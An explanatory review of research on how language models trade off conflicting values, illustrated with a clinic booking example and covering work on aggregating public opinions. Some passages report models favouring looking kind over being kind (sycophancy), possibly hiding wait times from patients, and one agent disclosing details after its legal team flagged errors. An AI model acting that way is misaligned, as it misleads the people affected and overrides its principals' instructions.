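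*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that, when given requests involving conflicting values, Claude Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question 60% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 42%, while none of four other models exceeded 5%. Asking may be the best response if the clinic hasn't said which tablets Mrs Hale takes, but it doesn't help if all the facts are known and the values still conflict.

#### When a lottery is a firm opinion

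In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, three of the kidney researchers (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) later found that models were far more willing than people to allocate a kidney at random. One patient's drinking, smoking, drug use or diet may have contributed to their kidney disease, and the other patient had no such history. People and the 12 models rated the first patient almost equally responsible for the behaviour (4.42 and 4.43 out of 5). Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models mostly chose random allocation. The models also endorsed the view that allocating the kidney by behaviour would be unfair.

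In the earlier study, drinking was one number in a profile. The later scenarios described one patient as receiving treatment because of the other's behaviour, which may have made the choice look like a punishment. The two studies also tested different sets of models.

Choosing at random can also be a definite answer here, as when a model consistently recommends a lottery on the grounds that blame shouldn't affect treatment. Counting random choices can't distinguish this from indecision, so the clinic would have to read the model's reasons.

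### Why models can agree on values and still choose differently

*Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) found that models agreed with people much more closely when asked about values in general. The models chose between two values, such as safety and transparency, for AI systems in medicine, banking, marketing and streaming. The human answers came from a 2022 survey of people who work on AI and a representative sample of Americans.

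The models consistently favoured safety over human autonomy and transparency. For the eight models that answered most consistently in a preliminary test of 23, rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.88 with the public and from 0.82 to 0.88 with AI practitioners. Choosing the most consistent models probably made the results look tidier than they would have for all 23.

The two Gemini Flash models and Phi-4 expressed no clear preference between fairness and privacy in more than half of their answers. This doesn't contradict the kidney study, because the tasks differ. "It depends" can be a sensible answer to such a general question, and giving it has no consequences for anyone. A model choosing between two patients is given details about them, and any answer, even a coin toss, determines who gets the kidney.

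The high correlations are also compatible with different choices, as the clinic's booking rules show.

| | Equal treatment | Preventing harm | Predictability | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' weights | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.20 | Strict order, 6.34 to 6.24 |
| Model's weights | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Urgent cases, 6.6 to 5.8 |

Both rank preventing harm first, equal treatment second and predictability third. Their rank correlation is a perfect 1, but they recommend different rules.

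Yamani and colleagues found a similar gap within the models. The models generally put privacy and fairness above performance when asked directly, but when they ranked proposed software features, they put performance first or second in three of the four settings. A manager who asked a model about its priorities could therefore get a booking system that reflects different ones.

### The weights behind a polite answer

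Values can also conflict in deciding what to say. If a friend asks about a terrible cake, honesty and kindness suggest different answers. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, estimated how language models make this trade-off, using a formula that psychologists had developed for people:

utility of a remark = w₁ × information + w₂ × social value + w₃ × presentation

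Information is the log probability that the listener will infer the speaker's true opinion. Social value is the average rating the listener will infer, because a higher rating feels better. Presentation measures how well the remark conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be seen to have. That balance, φ, runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. The speaker is more likely to choose a remark with higher utility.

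The invented figures below show how the first two terms work for a cake that deserves one star out of five.

| Remark | Chance the listener infers one star | Average rating inferred | Utility if w₁ = 0.7, w₂ = 0.3 | Utility if w₁ = 0.45, w₂ = 0.55 | Utility if w₁ = 0.3, w₂ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | **0.20** | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| "Not amazing" | 30% | 2.2 | −0.18 | **0.67** | 1.18 |
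| "Amazing" | 1% | 4.8 | −1.78 | 0.57 | **1.98** |

In the original experiments, people who wanted to be both honest and kind tended to choose indirect remarks such as "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues gave models the same kind of scenario with eight possible remarks, then inferred the weights placed on honesty and kindness from the models' choices.

Models that reasoned before answering projected more honesty. A small amount of reasoning raised φ by 0.23 on average, and more reasoning had about the same effect. The weight on information also rose for the Claude and OpenAI models, but not clearly for Gemini. Reasoning may not explain all of these differences, because some comparisons used different models, such as GPT-4o without reasoning and o4-mini with it.

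Instructions had a stronger effect on models than on people. When told to make someone feel good, the models put more weight on presentation but little on information or social value. Murthy and colleagues interpret this as a sign of sycophancy, in which the model tries more to look kind than to be kind. In *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, a summary of the work, Murthy and Qian (2025) warn that simple prompts can drastically change the balance between these values. For example, a clinic that told its model to "keep patients happy" might get letters that hide how long the wait is.

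The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama model using two sets of feedback and two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Feedback that stressed truthfulness and following instructions raised the weight the models gave to information, while feedback that stressed being helpful and harmless raised the weight they gave to social value. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. But both starting models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show whether their differences came from that training or from the original training text.

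### Testing whether agents weigh coherently

The comparisons with people don't settle whether a model's choices would be coherent by anyone's standards. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) proposes four conditions that don't depend on which values an agent favours.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Verdict stability | Rewording the case without changing a relevant fact doesn't change the choice |
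| Monotonicity | As one stake rises, the choice may switch but doesn't go back and forth |
| Decisiveness | The agent usually makes the same choice when the case is repeated |
| Pareto viability | The agent takes an option that everyone affected prefers and every authority allows |

They combine the four scores into one:

competence = (stability × monotonicity × decisiveness × Pareto viability)^(1/4)

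A serious failure on one condition therefore lowers the total sharply. An agent with three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 gets 0.52, although its ordinary average is 0.7.

The researchers tested nine models as agents in three simulated jobs. One agent detects a chemical leak but is told to wait for legal review. Another works for a smart-home company and can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. The third works for a financial service and is told to give a link to the privacy policy when a customer wants a direct answer. Each scenario had five wordings and five levels of severity, and the agents faced each combination 100 times. Further versions added facts that made one option clearly right.

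| Model | Chemical leak | Upgrade | Privacy question | Average | Largest shift from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 88 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 99 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 77 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 97 points |

These four include the models with the highest and lowest averages of the nine. The last column gives the largest change in how often a model took an action when the wording changed but the level of severity stayed the same. This worst-case difference exceeded 50 percentage points for eight of the nine models. Success in one job didn't predict success in another, so a clinic choosing a model to manage bookings couldn't rely on a good result for letters.

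Kimi and Claude both did fairly well on the privacy question with opposite policies. Claude almost always gave the details, and Kimi followed its instructions 85% to 90% of the time. But Claude kept disclosing the details even after the legal team said the documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the policy online.

Decisiveness is compatible with the hesitation that Dickerson and colleagues wanted to see more of, because an agent that always waits for a human counts as decisive. The measure penalises an agent that acts half the time without explanation. If Mrs Hale's place on the list has to depend on chance, the clinic should know that it does.

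### Are fixed weights a fair demand?

Even if a model always gives each value the same weight, its choice should change when the facts change. As the price of the upgrade rose from a small fee to half the customer's monthly pension, Claude went from recommending it 96% of the time to 2%. The same weights could produce both answers, because the higher price makes the upgrade much worse for the customer.

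People also seem to change how much weight they give each value depending on the situation. In the survey that Yamani and colleagues used, people's priorities depended partly on whether the system was for medicine, banking, marketing or streaming. A clinic might reasonably give preventing harm more weight during a flu outbreak than in a quiet month. Requiring a model to use the same weights everywhere would hold it to a standard that people don't meet and perhaps shouldn't try to meet.

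Libert and colleagues don't require fixed weights, but they concede that their score could favour rigid models, since a firm preference makes the first three conditions easy to satisfy. An agent with a strong omission bias could do well on those conditions by always waiting. Their study also didn't test people, so we can't tell how much a human employee's choices would vary with the wording.

A fairer requirement is that a model should change how it weighs values only when the facts give it a reason to. Chandak and colleagues ran a test of this kind on three models. Rewording the morally important sentences changed fewer than 9% of the recommendations, compared with 3% when the researchers asked the same question again. Reversing the moral meaning of those sentences changed 23%. These models were much steadier than the agents in the worst cases that Libert and colleagues found, perhaps because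 the tasks were so different.

The clinic could run the same test on its booking rules and ask the model each time to state the weight it gives each value. Mr Doyle can dispute a weight of 0.3 on equal treatment only if someone tells him about it.

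## Combining the views of many stakeholders

Other patients besides Mr Doyle might dispute the clinic's weights. Suppose the manager asks patients how the clinic should book appointments, and 300 reply. Of these, 150 want strict queue order, 114 want urgent cases first, and 36, all from outlying villages, want appointments that fit the bus timetable. The staff don't have time to read every reply, so the manager asks a model to combine them. The model could produce any of three outputs.

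| Output | Example | What the 36 get |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of what people said | "Half want strict queue order, 38% want urgent cases first and 12% want appointments that fit the bus timetable." | A mention, unless the summary is too short or the model overlooks them |
| A statement most people can accept | "The clinic should follow a clear rule and protect patients from harm while they wait." | A statement they can accept, but with nothing about buses |
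| A slate, meaning a set of statements that may conflict | One statement for queue order, another for urgency, and so on | A statement of their own, if the slate is long enough |

A common way to decide which groups deserve a place on the slate is to divide the people equally among the statements:

people needed for one statement = number of people ÷ number of statements

If the slate has five statements, a group needs 60 people to be guaranteed a place, so the villagers are too few. If it has nine, a group needs 34 (33.3, rounded up), so the villagers qualify. Whoever sets the length of the slate therefore decides whether the villagers have that guarantee.

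Each output is useful, but the manager could easily mistake one for another. Someone who read the shared statement as a summary would conclude that nobody had mentioned buses. Asking patients whether they agreed with the statement would not reveal the problem, because all 36 villagers might say yes.

### How well models summarise hundreds of opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, October 2025) introduced DeliberationBank, the largest test of such summaries. It covers ten questions, five with two sides (such as whether the government should accept more refugees) and five open-ended (such as how to improve tipping). For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, giving 3,000 opinions in all.

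Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion of their own and rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four points:

- representativeness, or how far it reflected the rater's own view;
- informativeness;
- neutrality;
- whether policymakers should use it.

Each person also compared the summary with another one.

#### Training a judge

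Zhu and colleagues wanted to compare how 18 models summarize sets of 10 to 300 opinions, and to score every summary from the viewpoint of each person whose opinion was in the set. That required almost 700,000 sets of scores, far too many to collect from people.

General-purpose language models were poor substitutes. Without examples in the prompt, their ratings had a correlation with people's of at most 0.4 on each of the four points, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged only about 0.20. Adding examples helped unevenly. With five examples, GPT-5 reached a correlation of 0.42 for representativeness but only 0.12 for informativeness.

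The order in which LLM judges read two summaries can also affect their verdicts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) describes a test in which judges could call a tie and had to reflect before deciding. They picked the same winner in both orders for only 8.9% to 29.2% of pairs. Some of the remaining pairs were consistent ties, which don't indicate order bias, but in 8.6% to 27.1% of pairs the judges called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other.

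Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, DeBERTa, on 3,600 of the human judgements. The model takes the question, one person's opinion and a summary as input, and predicts that person's four scores. On the 900 judgements held back for testing, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's scores.

A correlation of 0.48 means the judge accounts for about 23% of the variation in people's scores (0.48²). The clinic could not rely on it to predict whether Mr Doyle would feel represented by a particular summary. Averaging thousands of scores removes most of the random error but none of the systematic error. If the judge overrated long summaries, for instance, it would still favour wordy models however many summaries it scored.

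#### What the ranking can support

The table shows some of the 18 models' average scores, which run from 0 to 1. The last column converts them roughly to the raters' five-point scale.

| Model | Average score | On the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.622 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.617 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.614 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.609 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.594 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.571 | 3.6 |
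| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.550 | 3.4 |

The margins of error are only 0.003 to 0.006, but they cover only how much the scores varied when a model wrote its summaries again. They don't include the judge's errors, so the order of the leading models means little.

The researchers compared the judge's ranking with people's for only five models. The rank correlation was 0.70 for the overall score and 0.60 for representativeness, the most relevant measure for the villagers. A random order of the five models would match people's ranking at least that well about 12% and 18% of the time, respectively. Agreement was higher on the other three measures (0.90 to 1.00). The evidence is better for distinguishing strong summarisers from weak ones than for choosing between GPT-5 and Claude.

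The judge also did much worse on new subjects. Its rank correlations with people's scores were between 0.38 and 0.49 on the original ten questions, but between 0.05 and 0.23 on two questions it had not seen in training, about phones in schools and flexible working. A clinic would probably learn very little from using it to score summaries about booking rules.

#### How much minority views lose

To test whether summaries neglect minorities, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. They also asked the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. They counted those who said yes as the minority and everyone else, including people who weren't sure, as the majority.

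Every model's summaries represented the minority less well than the majority. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs, or about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and was about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall score.

Some of this gap may be acceptable. A summary that gives 12% of its space to 12% of the patients will probably leave out some of their reasons, so they may rate it lower. People can also be wrong about whether most others disagree with them. The same judge scored all the summaries, so if it tends to mark down unusual opinions, that would look like a fault shared by every model. Asking members of the minority to rate the summaries themselves would help settle this.

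A problem of this size would hardly show in an average score. If the clinic's summary scored 0.08 lower with the 36 villagers than with everyone else, the overall average would fall by only about 0.01 (0.12 × 0.08), so the clinic would have to look at the villagers' scores separately to notice the difference.

#### Length and order of the input

Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models fail to make use of larger sets. But the first 100 opinions may already contain most of the common views, so the rest add little for a summary to capture. A set of that size can still miss rare views. Among 100 of the clinic's replies chosen at random, about 12 would mention the bus, but a request made by only 2 of the 300 patients would be missing almost half the time.

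The evidence that language models are sensitive to the order of opinions is weaker than some accounts suggest. The abstract of the DeliberationBank paper lists this sensitivity as a weakness, and *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which argues for using AI in public deliberation, repeats the claim. However, an appendix to the revised DeliberationBank paper reports no consistent effect of order.

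Order did matter somewhat in a different setting, where a model summarized three long articles rather than 300 short replies. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write neutral overviews of 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, using all six possible orders. The overviews were slightly closer in meaning to whichever article came first, and position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in that measure. Position had no significant effect on measures of shared wording or factual consistency.

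Grouping similar writers together may be riskier. *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024) reports that when researchers sorted social media posts by dialect, summaries from three of seven older models drew heavily on the posts at the beginning. A clinic that files its replies by postcode could put the replies from all 36 villagers at the end, where a model might neglect them. The clinic could check for this in a few minutes by shuffling the replies and comparing several summaries.

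### A statement most people can accept

A summary can report a disagreement without doing anything to resolve it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system to look for a position that a group could share. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works with small groups, usually of five, who never talk to one another directly:

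1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and selects the leading drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, then write criticisms of the winner.
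6. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the participants vote again.

The voting rule can favour a compromise that few people would rank first. Suppose two patients rank draft A first, B second and C third, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. Only one patient ranks B first, but B wins because it beats both A and C by 3 to 2 in head-to-head comparisons.

The rule counts how many people prefer each draft, not how strongly they prefer it. If the clinic's other 264 patients slightly preferred a shorter statement that left out buses, the shorter statement would win 264 to 36, even if the villagers cared a great deal. An earlier version of the system could give priority to the least satisfied person. That would protect the villagers better, but it assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and it rewards people for exaggerating.

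#### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, 75 participants who weren't professional mediators were trained to mediate and promised a bonus for writing the statement their group liked best. The groups preferred the language model's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The model's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found no significant difference between the two in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

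The criticisms improved the statements. Participants chose the revised version over the original 64% to 68% of the time. To check that participants weren't just rewarding their own effort, the researchers had another set of groups compare revisions that used their criticisms with new statements that ignored them. These groups ranked the revisions higher.

Groups also became less divided. In one set, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. Groups that used the machine moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, although both happened. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, gave similar results.

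To measure how much each side contributed to a statement, the researchers converted the texts into numbers and placed each one on a line between "agree" and "disagree". The minority side made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 after the criticisms.

This is good evidence that the machine did not simply side with the majority. However, a single line can only show how far a statement favors queue order or urgency. The villagers' request about the bus is a separate issue, so a statement could be in the right place on the line without mentioning it.

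#### Later tests and criticism

Experiments that removed parts of the system suggested that the simulated election contributed most to its success. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) found less benefit from the election in a small rerun with Gemma 2 9B. On a measure meant to protect the worst-represented person, where lower is better, the method scored 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with fifty. Taking the best of several drafts did better. Language models supplied the scores, so the rerun doesn't show what real groups would have preferred. The original system also relied on a model trained on people's rankings, which predicted their preferences better than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro with only a prompt.

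Other critics question the goal of these systems. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas did not say people should deliberate in order to reach consensus. A system built to maximise agreement may therefore cut short the discussion it is supposed to help. The paper also cites Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of training data, voting rule and target already settles what deliberation is for.

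Tessler and colleagues answer part of this concern by noting that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. They also acknowledge that the system doesn't check facts. If all five members of a group wrongly believed that the Thursday bus still ran, their statement could repeat the error.

### A statement for each sizeable group

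Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, don't try to find one statement for everybody. Their method produces a slate, and they proved that the slate represents large enough groups fairly, provided that a language model can do two things perfectly:

- predict how well any statement would represent a given person;
- write the statement that best represents a given number of people from a larger set.

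The method then builds the slate one statement at a time. To choose nine statements for the clinic's 300 patients, it would look for the statement that best represents some group of 33 or 34 people, judging each statement by how well it satisfies the least satisfied person in the group. It would assign that group to the chosen statement, set those people aside and repeat with the remaining patients.

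The result satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. Each statement has an equal share of people assigned to it, give or take one, and the following situation can't arise:

a group has at least (number of people ÷ number of statements) members, some possible statement would satisfy all of them to a certain level, and every one of them has a statement that falls below that level

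The phrase "every one of them" makes the guarantee weaker than it may sound. Suppose all 36 villagers would rate a statement about buses 5 out of 5. The condition forbids giving 34 or more of them a statement they would rate lower, so at least 3 must get one they would rate 5, but the other 33 have no guarantee. In practice the method should do much better for them, because it assigns statements to whole blocks of people with similar views.

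#### The trial on abortion policy

Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They collected opinions from 100 US residents and used the system to reduce them to five statements. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched each person to one statement, with 20 people per statement. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

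This result is impressive for such a divisive subject, and it came from people rather than an LLM judge. But with 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 members to be sure of a place on the slate. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a group like the villagers, who make up 12% of the clinic's patients. Also, the researchers matched people to statements after seeing their ratings, whereas a reader of the slate would not know which patient went with which statement.

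#### When the model makes mistakes

The proof assumes that the model's predictions are perfect. Two of the original researchers and a colleague wrote a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), to address this. They call the first system largely a proof of concept and acknowledge that its guarantee no longer holds when the model makes mistakes.

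They proved a weaker guarantee that allows for errors. As the model gets worse, a group has to be larger before the guarantee applies, and its members have to be more poorly represented before the slate counts as unfair. If the errors raised the required size by a quarter, for example, a place that normally requires 36 people would require 45, and the villagers would lose their protection. The method can be used without knowing how large the errors are, but then the clinic couldn't tell from the slate whether the villagers were still protected.

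The new version also limits the total length of the slate instead of the number of statements:

words a group can claim = total words × group's share of the people

On a 100-word slate, the villagers can claim 12 words, which is enough for the 11-word sentence "Patients from the villages need appointments that fit the bus timetable". Allotting words in proportion to each group's size also avoids misrepresenting how popular each view is. If nine people in ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, giving each view one sentence of the same length would make them look equally popular.

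Boehmer and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply this method to drug reviews and to comments from Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's statements. The method scored higher than four simpler ones on satisfaction and proportionality. The researchers used a language model to estimate how the original writers would react, so these results are weaker evidence than the abortion trial of how people would feel.

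### Asking which value is wiser

The methods described so far count people. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes a different approach, the moral graph, in which participants judge one another's values. It has three main steps:

1. Each person's values become short "values cards", which describe what that person thinks is important in a particular situation.
2. A language model writes a story about someone who moves from one value to another in that situation.
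3. Other participants read the story and say whether the person became wiser.

Each judgement that one value is wiser than another becomes an arrow between them. A wiser value should clarify what was important about the earlier one or balance it against something else that matters. For example, a patient might start by wanting everyone to wait the same amount of time, then decide that what matters is everyone having a fair chance of being seen. If enough people considered that change wise, the arrow would point to the second value.

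This could help the villagers, because a value held by 36 people can win if the other 264 recognise its merit. But it could also leave them with nothing, because the method does not guarantee any group a place.

A representative sample of Americans produced a graph with only one small cycle. In a cycle, people judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C, so none of the three ranks highest. The near absence of cycles shows that participants' judgements were largely consistent, but not that they chose the right values. A well-written story could make almost any change of mind sound like progress, and the paper acknowledges that participants may not have used "wiser" in the intended sense. The cards also depend on models correctly identifying what people value, and models do this less well in long conversations than in short texts.

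Even a perfect graph would not determine which rule the clinic should adopt. Patients could agree that a fair chance of being seen is the wiser value and still disagree about how many of the 100 monthly appointments to reserve for people who come by bus.

### The case for using AI in public decisions

People have good reasons to want faster ways to combine opinions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States took 20 years to revise its rules for allocating kidneys. Critics had objected to the existing approach, partly because it might be unfair to older patients. Public consultations to address these concerns led to a ten-factor formula that doctors and patient groups praised.

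Citizens' assemblies are quicker but usually have only 50 to 200 members. Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI could extend this kind of deliberation to far more people by translating, summarising and helping them put their views into words, at little extra cost per person. They want AI to support human judgement without replacing it, and recommend that people check its output, choose from several options and remain free to do without it. They also say the evidence so far shows that these tools work in carefully designed settings, but not that they work reliably everywhere.

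Supporters of AI disagree about whether it should write the shared statement. Enríquez and colleagues prefer systems that find agreement among things people have already written, because a model that writes its own consensus may take over the participants' job. Under this approach, the clinic would look for a sentence written by a patient that both the queue and the urgency camps support. But Fish and colleagues point out that the best compromise may be one that nobody has written down.

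BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the relationships between the people deliberating. The Habermas Machine keeps participants apart. This frees them from social pressure, but it also prevents a patient who wants strict queue order from meeting the villager who missed the bus.

### Can people check how their view was handled?

It is much harder for patients to find out why a language model left their request out of a statement than to count the votes in a ballot they lost. Tessler and colleagues accept that this lack of transparency can undermine the legitimacy of the result. Nobody can easily tell whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions reflects them fairly, or even whether it includes opinions that no one gave.

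They suggest showing participants how the system predicts they will rank the drafts, so that they can correct it. A villager who saw that the system predicted she would prefer the draft without buses could object before the election. A second AI could also look for flaws in the statement, though people would have to trust that AI too.

They also propose combining opinions in stages. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten and agree on one statement per table. The system would then combine these statements ten at a time. Participants could read their own table's statement and follow what happened to it at each later stage.

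Working in stages could make it easier to spot where a view disappears, but also easier to lose it, and how people are grouped could matter as much as the model. If the clinic divided its 300 patients at random among 30 tables, there would be about one villager at each. If every table dropped the request that only one member made, no statement would mention buses, and the later stages could not restore the request. If the villagers sat together, they would fill three tables and most of a fourth, and their request would at least reach the next stage.

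People who distrust the process may also stay away. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not seen what such a system produces, so some might change their minds. If the sceptics stay away and their priorities differ from everyone else's, even a perfect summary of the replies would misrepresent the public.

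Simulated participants would be a poor replacement for the sceptics. They would probably overstate agreement, as the title of *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) suggests. Predicting individual choices, as in Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, would still give the sceptics no chance to object.

With only 300 replies, the clinic can do some checks that a national government can't. It could number the replies, list the ones each sentence of the summary is based on, and let patients look up their own reply. It could also ring ten of the 36 villagers, read them the summary and ask what is missing.
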